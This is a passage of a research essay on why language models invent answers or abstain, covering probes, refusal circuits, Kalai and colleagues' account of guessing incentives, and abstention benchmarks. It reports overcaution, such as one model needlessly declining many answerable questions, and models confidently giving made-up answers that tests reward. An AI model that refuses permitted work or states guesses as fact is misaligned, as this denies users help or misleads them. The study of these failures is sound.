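Some unfamiliar inputs did not cause this reversion to a constant. When the researchers altered images of digits to fool a network, the internal signal grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. Blurred faces pushed an age estimator towards its constant, as expected, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it resembles something the network uses. The researchers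 say they can't yet predict when reversion will occur.

Other networks make the opposite error, extending the last trend in their data indefinitely. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a classifier cannot do this because its probabilities must add up to one. It adds that converging to a constant may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than an absurd number. In the invented example, the answer "forbidden" looks just like a considered ruling.

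Reversion can also lead to caution, depending on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues had networks sort images into ten classes. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned nothing. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The researchers trained a second network to predict the points that each choice would earn. The constant it reverted to was −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images became noisier. Under the same scoring, answering "forbidden" in the religious-law example without considering the question would earn $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-4) = -1$ on average, so abstaining would again be better.

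### What unfamiliar training examples teach

A chatbot produces one token after another rather than choosing among three answers. If it reverted completely, it would produce common words regardless of the question, but in practice it reverts only partly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as a plain text predictor, it wrote "Pickleball". The model had no facts about the name, but the rest of the sentence was familiar and limited the guess to sports.

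Fine-tuning changes which guess a model makes. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, considered fine-tuning questions that require knowledge the pre-trained model lacks. The model cannot easily learn the right answer to each one, but it can still reduce its penalty by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The researchers call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

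$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

This is nearly the same formula as before, except that the sum covers only $D_{\text{unf}}$, the unfamiliar examples, with $s_i$ as the target answer or reward for each.

That difference can change which answer the model drifts towards. Suppose the pre-trained model has no information about the subjects of 100 of the 1,000 religious-law questions, and the people who wrote the answers put "ask a scholar" for 80 of those 100. Under the first formula, the model drifts towards "forbidden", the most common answer overall, while under the second it drifts towards "ask a scholar", the right habit for questions it cannot answer.

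Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. For the first model, the target answers were spread evenly across the four letters. For the second, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those for familiar questions were still spread evenly. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second's moved towards an even split between B and C.

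Answering trivia questions is closer to what a chatbot does. In one test, a model trained on the correct answer to every training question increasingly gave wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions. A second model was trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar training questions, and it did the same on unfamiliar test questions. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity. It gave that reply about equally often whether or not it could answer the question. The choice of training questions paired with "I don't know" therefore mattered more than the number of them.

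Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when training penalized "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, and it abstained when there was no such penalty.

When a second model supplies the score, it may be unfamiliar with the facts it judges. Kang and colleagues found that such a *reward model* can give high scores to false statements about obscure subjects, which trains the first model to produce more of them. They trained a more conservative reward model on answers from the same pre-trained model, so that it mostly gave unfamiliar statements low scores. With this reward model, 80% of the statements in generated plot summaries were true, compared with 54% under an ordinary reward model and 45% after plain fine-tuning. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the plainly fine-tuned model described a yellow, furry dog who lives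 with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model said only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

These experiments used one fairly small model, fine-tuned for one task at a time. Kang and colleagues also point out that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

More recent work supports the general idea that fine-tuning should match what a model has already learned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested several ways of doing this on a mix of answerable questions and questions with false premises, invented concepts or made-up nouns. One method, Recall Rewrite, refused more of the unanswerable questions in all three groups. It also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so part of its success may come from a greater tendency to refuse any question.

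### How a familiar name switches off refusal

Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions only if something inside the model marks them as unfamiliar. Researchers at Anthropic looked for this signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another.

In chat, the model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that cause this refusal. The chat format activates them, so declining is the default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for him activate a "known answer" group, which suppresses the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers checked this by strengthening the "known answer" features in the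 Batkin question. The model then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The same mechanism can also produce wrong answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer, as it had when asked about a less famous researcher. The model had apparently treated familiarity with the person as knowledge of the particular fact. A model could make the same mistake if asked about a ruling by Maimonides on a matter he never discussed, since his name is very familiar.

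This account of the circuit is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary to get clear effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found related signals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. Changing these signals could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known people or invent details about unknown ones. The signals were present before the model was fine-tuned for chat, so the pre-trained model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. This suggests that fine-tuning only had to connect the unfamiliar names to "I don't know", which fits the trivia experiment well.

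The signal does not depend on whether the model's information is true. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an informal follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that Gemma shares such features across languages. In Arabic, the model sometimes placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the same interventions worked on this false belief.

### What probes can read from the model's state

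Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for each question. Researchers can do less work by training a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from a model's internal numbers. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave older models only a subject's name, such as Napoleon, and trained a probe to predict how many questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' actual accuracy, compared with at most 0.32 for views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of fame. When the researchers trained Llama 2 further on articles about certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose.

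Researchers can also apply a probe after a model has processed the whole question but before it begins to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and were better predictors than the models' stated confidence. When a model replied "I don't know" without being prompted to do so, the question usually had a low probe score.

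Some of this success may come from the wording of the question. A probe could learn that models usually answer questions about 2025 incorrectly without detecting anything about what the model knows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with predictors that used only the question's text and category. In Qwen3-1.7B, using the internal state improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by about three percentage points or less, which was within the noise. The gain was larger for predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, at 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in a small Gemma model.

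Qwen's refusals had little to do with whether it could answer correctly. Kazei asked it 784 questions, of which 153 were about obscure facts from before its training cutoff, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen declined none of these and got about two thirds of them wrong. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. A model like this may decline a question because it mentions 2026 and then make up an answer to an equally difficult one about 1968.

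Kazei also found no feature in Qwen dedicated to inventing answers. The model seems to attempt an answer by default, and the answer is false when the model lacks the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Training may explain some of the difference between models. Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such step. Of the three small models that Kazei compared, Llama 3.2 had the strongest internal signal of whether its answer would be right, and that signal carried over best from one set of questions to another. A larger Qwen model made little difference, so size alone probably does not explain Llama's stronger signal. But Kazei compared only one Llama model, so the link to its training is a guess.

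A signal that researchers can read may still have little effect on the answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. Part of the difference lies in the names themselves, since the model's representation of a name before any processing was enough to separate the groups with 83% accuracy. But another detector separated obscure real places from common ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain by spelling.

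The model often invented an answer even when its internal state marked a name as fake. Galeone and colleagues tried pushing that state further in the direction that marks a name as fake. One version of this reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% of the questions about fake entities, but another increased them. The direction that produces refusals was almost perpendicular to the one that marks names as fake. A direction between the two worked better, raising refusals from 13% to 60% on plausible-sounding fakes such as the "Treaty of Valmora".

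These results seem to conflict with *Do I Know This Entity?*, which found features that controlled refusal in the same family of models. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times and saw no change. Their feature was in layer 22 of 26, while the strongest features from the earlier study were in layer 9, according to the forum post. A signal that appears late may have too few layers left to affect the answer.

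Kazei's interventions also show that a model can start a refusal without completing it. By changing Qwen's internal state, he could make it begin every reply with the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of those replies ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing it to start with those words, without changing its internal state, worked just as well.

### From names to reasoning

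Nearly all of this evidence concerns names and isolated facts. A question of law or medicine may be new only in how it combines familiar names.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the trivia probe to maths problems, which gives a first test of whether the findings carry over. The probe worked on simple sums, but on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps, it did little better than chance, and more training examples did not help. The signal it had detected in factual questions did not predict whether the model would reason correctly through these longer problems.

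*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) did find an internal signal for reasoning. Probes trained directly on mathematics and programming problems predicted success, but the signal became harder to read when the model reasoned for longer. The table shows the paper's mathematics results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning effort users can adjust. The last three columns give the chance that a predictor ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will fail, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

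| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Simple probe | More flexible probe | Question wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

A likely reason is that the probe reads the model's state before the reasoning starts. At that point the model either has the fact it needs for a factual question or does not, but much of what decides the outcome of a long calculation has yet to happen. The more flexible probe recovered most of the loss at high effort, so some of the information is still present but harder to read. But on another set of competition problems, the flexible probe did worse than the simple one.

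That set also included data on how difficult students had found each problem. Before the models started work, probes of their internal states could predict this human difficulty much better than the models' own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. Even the human-difficulty signal may have little basis for a question that no person has tried to answer.

Models can also combine facts internally, in steps that researchers can trace. Anthropic's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom a doctor should check for. Features for her symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never named, and these led the model to suggest checking for visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed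 the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a disease of the bile ducts or gallbladder. But this was a textbook case, and the researchers chose examples in which their method worked. The experiment shows that the model can reach a familiar diagnosis through an intermediate step, but not what it would do with a patient whose symptoms fit no known disease.

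The halakhic question about cultured beef is unfamiliar in a different way from the question about Michael Batkin. Beef, laboratories and halakhah are all common subjects in training data. If the mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku works the same way here, these words would suppress the "can't answer" features and the model would answer. There is also little reason to expect the shrinking signal that Kang and colleagues saw in distorted photographs, since the question resembles thousands of ordinary ones. The model would be more likely to answer that cultured beef is beef, and none of the mechanisms found so far would detect that whether it counts as beef is the point in dispute.

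## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that lacks an answer can say so, but many models produce a plausible guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both stages of training. Pre-training makes some false statements unavoidable in a model that imitates text well, even if the text it learns from contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge models by tests that award nothing for doing so. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which builds such models and runs such tests.

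### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern. A model can learn Einstein's because many texts repeat it, but it cannot work out a stranger's. Spelling does follow patterns, and models rarely get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues make this contrast precise by using the model to sort true statements from false ones. Half the statements come from real text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible falsehoods. Then

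$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here, $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the sorter misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text. It measures one kind of miscalibration, and pre-training tends to make it small.

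The sorter accepts statements that the model rates as likely and rejects the rest, and both kinds of sorting error lead the model to write falsehoods. If the sorter accepts a falsehood, the model gives it a noticeable probability and will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects many true statements, then real text contains many statements that the model rates as unlikely. A calibrated model writes such low-rated statements as often as they appear in real text, and most of those it writes are false because falsehoods far outnumber truths. For a stranger's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the sorter can do little better than chance at telling them apart.

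The next step is to estimate how often a model will meet such a question. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed by counting what appears in it exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices in a collection are the only notice for that person, about 20% of further notices will probably be for people the collection never mentions. For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

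$$\text{err} + \delta \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. The smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question is $m$. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the second and third terms of the bound are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less $\delta$. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that did not include questions or the option of replying "I don't know".

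The theorem uses facts that appear once only to estimate the error rate. The errors themselves come from questions that the training data never answer, so the theorem applies directly to one kind of unprecedented question. But it assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. The roe of a new fish is permitted because of a rule, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for that question. The theorem also doesn't explain every invented answer. Most publications appear several times, in catalogues and on their authors' web pages, yet models have often invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version that *Nature* published, suggests that this happens simply because a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

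### Doubt as a figure of speech

Training text also contains admissions of ignorance, so a model might learn from text alone when to make them. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch, without fine-tuning, on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They measured the model's *perplexity* on short descriptions of historical events. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability.

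Average perplexity was 31 for descriptions of 92 real events, 75 for 92 invented events, and 133 for 92 real events with an invented act added. In one of the last group, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and presents the art of flying. Few of the descriptions of real events appeared word for word in the training data, so the model had learned something about which people and events belong together.

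The model used phrases such as "I do not know" or "I have not heard" less often when answering unfamiliar questions (3.5% of answers) than familiar ones (8.3%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the etiquette of the imperial court. In the old texts, a minister often says "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed, confident answer. The model reproduced this formula when a question resembled those exchanges.

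The comparison rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, and the researchers call it suggestive. They have firmer evidence that the doubt a model expresses does not track what it knows. As training went on, the model separated real from invented events more clearly, but it expressed doubt about unfamiliar questions no more often. Tests on English and Japanese models also found no useful expression of doubt, and the Japanese models hardly hedged. The largest of these models had 1.56 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Counting stock phrases also misses doubt expressed in other words.

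The events with an invented act resemble an unprecedented question made of familiar parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name could suppress a refusal, but in these events a familiar name in an unheard-of situation produced the highest perplexity. A model's probabilities may therefore show that a combination is new, even when its answer does not. Some of the perplexity could also come from the odd subject matter, since few examination candidates in the training data would have discussed flying.

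### What a guess is worth

Fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, as it did for Llama 2 on trivia questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores give developers a reason to limit this training. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than "I don't know", which is also why students guess on multiple-choice exams.

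"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, lower than a fair answer with factual errors, which might score 5 or 6.

The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined almost none. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is better by accuracy alone, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier, lower score came from declining questions.

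Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns nothing. A guess then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points and should decline. At 80% it can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ and should answer.

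| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score when 60% sure | Average score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

In the experiment by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, the image classifier that lost 4 points for each error worked under the same rule, with a threshold of 80%. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. For example, a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym.

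### Objections to the account

Kalai and colleagues prove their claim about pre-training mathematically, but their claim about test scores relies on an inference about how companies behave. They show that a developer who reduces a model's guessing will see it score lower on accuracy-based tests. They did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see which one guessed more.

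People may also reward guessing directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests encourage guessing, but adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. A reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference, and changing how public tests are scored would not remove it.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the statistical account alongside a formal proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is still avoidable because a model can abstain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the truth. Under that definition,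 "I don't know" counts as a failure whenever an answer exists, even though it disappoints users without misleading them.

The scoring rule is hardest to apply to open questions. It has scores only for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues concede that these categories are incomplete. A useful reply about cultured beef would set out the competing analogies and identify the safer course, but the rule has no score for such a reply. The rule also needs an answer key. A tester could enter "the question is open" as the right answer, but the model would then have to identify the question as open, which is different from not knowing the answer.

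### How wrong answers are worded

If models are rewarded for guessing, they should answer even when a question is missing a detail. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers asked 142 factual questions, each both in full and with its subject left out. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers.

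The models asked for clarification, or occasionally declined, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, or 5.7%, stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

Across complete and incomplete questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but because most errors had no hedge, wording barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Sadi and colleagues measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a right one, with ties counting half. They got 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Wrong answers included a hedge slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3%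 against 22.3%), but chance could explain the difference.

An unhedged answer did not necessarily sound certain. The raters put plain statements, along with weak hedges such as "likely", in a middle category, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used words such as "definitely". The researchers also told the models to answer concisely and kept their reasoning to a minimum, either of which could have reduced hedging. They tested no proprietary models.

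A scoring error in the study illustrates the complaint about tests, because it would have penalised models for asking for clarification. Two raters agreed closely with each other, but both had marked many of these requests as wrong answers. The team found the error in an audit and relabelled 247 replies as abstentions.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Training that makes models better at solving problems can make them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. The models almost never declined when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions. They did best on questions with no known answer, with a near-perfect score on one such set. That success may not carry over to a new question of law, because many texts describe famous open questions as unanswered, but no text does so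 for a question nobody has asked.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had deleted necessary information, and they often made up what was missing. When one of them, s1.1, had more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention did not change on one set of questions and got worse on another. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers.

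Tülu 3's developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can compare how often it abstains at each stage. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences made it abstain more often on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, made it abstain less often. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers makes models worse at handling unclear questions, which fits the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

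The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old. A small Llama model, which agreed with people 88% of the time, judged the answers. Later results are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models decline robot instructions that they cannot carry out properly, and found that more reasoning made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 abstain less often. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence from different media, and found that step-by-step reasoning brought abstention closer to human judgement in eight of ten models.

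These two results are compatible. Part of the improvement in the second test came from models answering questions they had needlessly declined before, so in both tests reasoning pushed models towards an answer, which helps if the evidence contains one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain, so the failure may again be that the internal signal does not carry through to the reply.

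### Stated penalties and second attempts

The easiest remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When each question came with a stated penalty of 1, the average score after penalties rose for all four models, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. Higher stated penalties made the models decline more often, with one exception. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still guessed so often that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

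The researchers also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results when the question stated no penalty. The figures for wrong answers come from subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by a point due to rounding.

| Model | Right without check | Right with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
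|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 avoided about 30 wrong answers and lost 7 right ones for every 100 questions, while Grok 4 avoided 32 and lost 13. Many users would accept that trade, but it lowers all four models' scores on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The check also takes three runs instead of one, and it misses any mistake that the model makes twice, so it won't catch a model that classes cultured beef as ordinary beef every time.

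A general instruction can also reduce guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when a model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without many more needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that the prompt taught the models to reason about uncertainty.

### Training models to abstain

Older models seldom declined specialist questions. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), for example, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained only 3.66% of the time on questions about Islamic law. Some newer models decline so often that guessing is no longer their main fault, which suggests that developers can train models to be cautious despite the incentives to guess.

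*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, the Claude models between 36% and 48%, and OpenAI's Astra 63%. The testers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that knew the subject should now have abstained nearly every time, but abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. Only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically reliable rise, of about 11 points each. Most of the abstention was therefore general caution rather than a response to the missing answer. Some of that caution was probably justified, since a model may not know the answer even when it is on the list.

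A test on satellite images gives a better measure of how often cautious models decline to answer questions that have answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) let models call up images and maps before answering, and included 12 questions that the available evidence could not settle. Each model attempted these questions three times, and Astra correctly abstained in all 36 runs. But it also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required it to recognise something. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly abstained in 35 of the 36 runs, and needlessly abstained in only 4.2% of the recognition runs.

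Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Astra usually answered "insufficient evidence" after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image. The comparison with Opus 5.5 also shows that a model can identify nearly all the unanswerable questions in a set without declining many of the others. However, the unanswerable questions here were ones where the images lacked the evidence, which may be easier for a model to check than whether a legal question is open.

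### Asking for the missing fact

When a user has left something out, the model can ask for it, and the user still gets a useful answer, only later. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, the five models answered 471 incomplete questions and got about 226 right. If they had asked every time, the users would have needed to send one more message, but the models would have avoided about 245 wrong answers. A model can also avoid the delay by answering and stating its assumption, which these models rarely did.

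Models may guess because of their training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3's abstention on questions with missing context fell most sharply when it learned from example answers, and suggest that the examples contained too few such questions. They did not test whether adding more would help. Asking the user for the missing fact also works only if the user has it. A doctor can supply a patient's weight, but not the result of a trial that nobody has run.

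### Abstaining when models disagree

Several models can check one another's answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) used an earlier version of this idea, comparing repeated answers from a single model. The number of matching answers was a better guide to when to abstain than the probability the model gave its answer.

*When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, a 2026 workshop paper by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, describes a system that uses disagreement between models to decide when to abstain. They tested it on quotations from the Qur'an and hadith, which language models sometimes get wrong. The system collected seven outputs on each quoted passage from models of different families and abstained when too many disagreed with the majority. Accuracy passed the reference score from a public leaderboard once the system abstained on 14% of passages. It reached 94% when the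 system abstained on 44%, including some passages it would have got right. These results come from development data, because the leaderboard's organisers have not released the answers to the final test.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), Rushdi and colleagues chose the cut-off for disagreement by a method that allows for luck. For each possible cut-off, the tester takes questions with known answers and counts how many the system would answer and how many of those it would get wrong. If it gets 6 out of 100 wrong, the observed error rate is 6%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper limit of 11.5% with 95% confidence, while a simpler formula, Hoeffding's, gives 18%. The tester picks the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping the upper limit below the acceptable error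 rate. If no cut-off qualifies, the tester reports that the system cannot meet the target. Rushdi and colleagues made the limit stricter because they tried many cut-offs, and one might look good by chance.

The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. This is reasonable for quotations, which can be checked against a fixed text, but an unprecedented question is almost by definition unlike those earlier questions. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence for unprecedented questions. Models that learned from similar text can share the same wrong analogy, so seven of them may agree that cultured beef is beef. Disagreement is more informative because it may show that a question is open, but only if the system gives the user the competing answers instead of just declining.

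### When retrieval finds nothing

Retrieval can supply an existing answer that the model lacks. It can also find the separate rules that an answer follows from, such as the rules on fish and on roe, but the model still has to combine them.

Retrieved documents can be on the right subject without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it holds enough information for a definite answer. The strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, usually answered well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. They sometimes answered correctly from insufficient text, because it helped them recall what they had already learned or filled part of the gap. A system that declines whenever the text is insufficient would lose those correct answers, so the paper's method uses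 both the sufficiency of the text and the model's own confidence to decide when to decline.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring incentives applies equally to a model with a search engine, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds no answer.

Better search cannot find a ruling that nobody has made. A model that searched a library older than cultured beef for a ruling on it would find relevant passages on slaughter, on milk and meat, and on what counts as part of an animal, but none that classifies cultured beef. The model could still quote these passages accurately to support a yes or a no, and the citations would make its guess look better founded than one from memory.

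The failed search is still useful if the model reports it properly. After thoroughly searching a known collection, a model can report which works it covered and that none of them contains a ruling on the question. It cannot do this from memory, because it cannot distinguish a ruling that does not exist from one it fails to recall. But the empty search result does not show whether the beef is permitted or forbidden.

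## What happens when a model is asked a new question of religious law?

When a search finds no ruling, a model may still have related passages to reason from. *AI and Jewish Law* (Broyde, 2025) describes how GPT-4 responded when asked whether a man of priestly descent who is married to another man may give the priestly blessing. Almost nobody had written about this question when Michael Broyde, a law professor at Emory University and former director of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court, asked it in 2023. Other researchers have asked various models hundreds of questions about Islamic law, but most of these have answers in books.

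### A priest married to a man

A *kohen*, or priest, is a man whose male line goes back to Aaron, the brother of Moses. The Torah tells the priests to bless the people, and their descendants still do so in synagogue. Priests must also follow some rules that do not apply to other Jews, such as not marrying a divorced woman. The ban on sex between men applies to every Jewish man.

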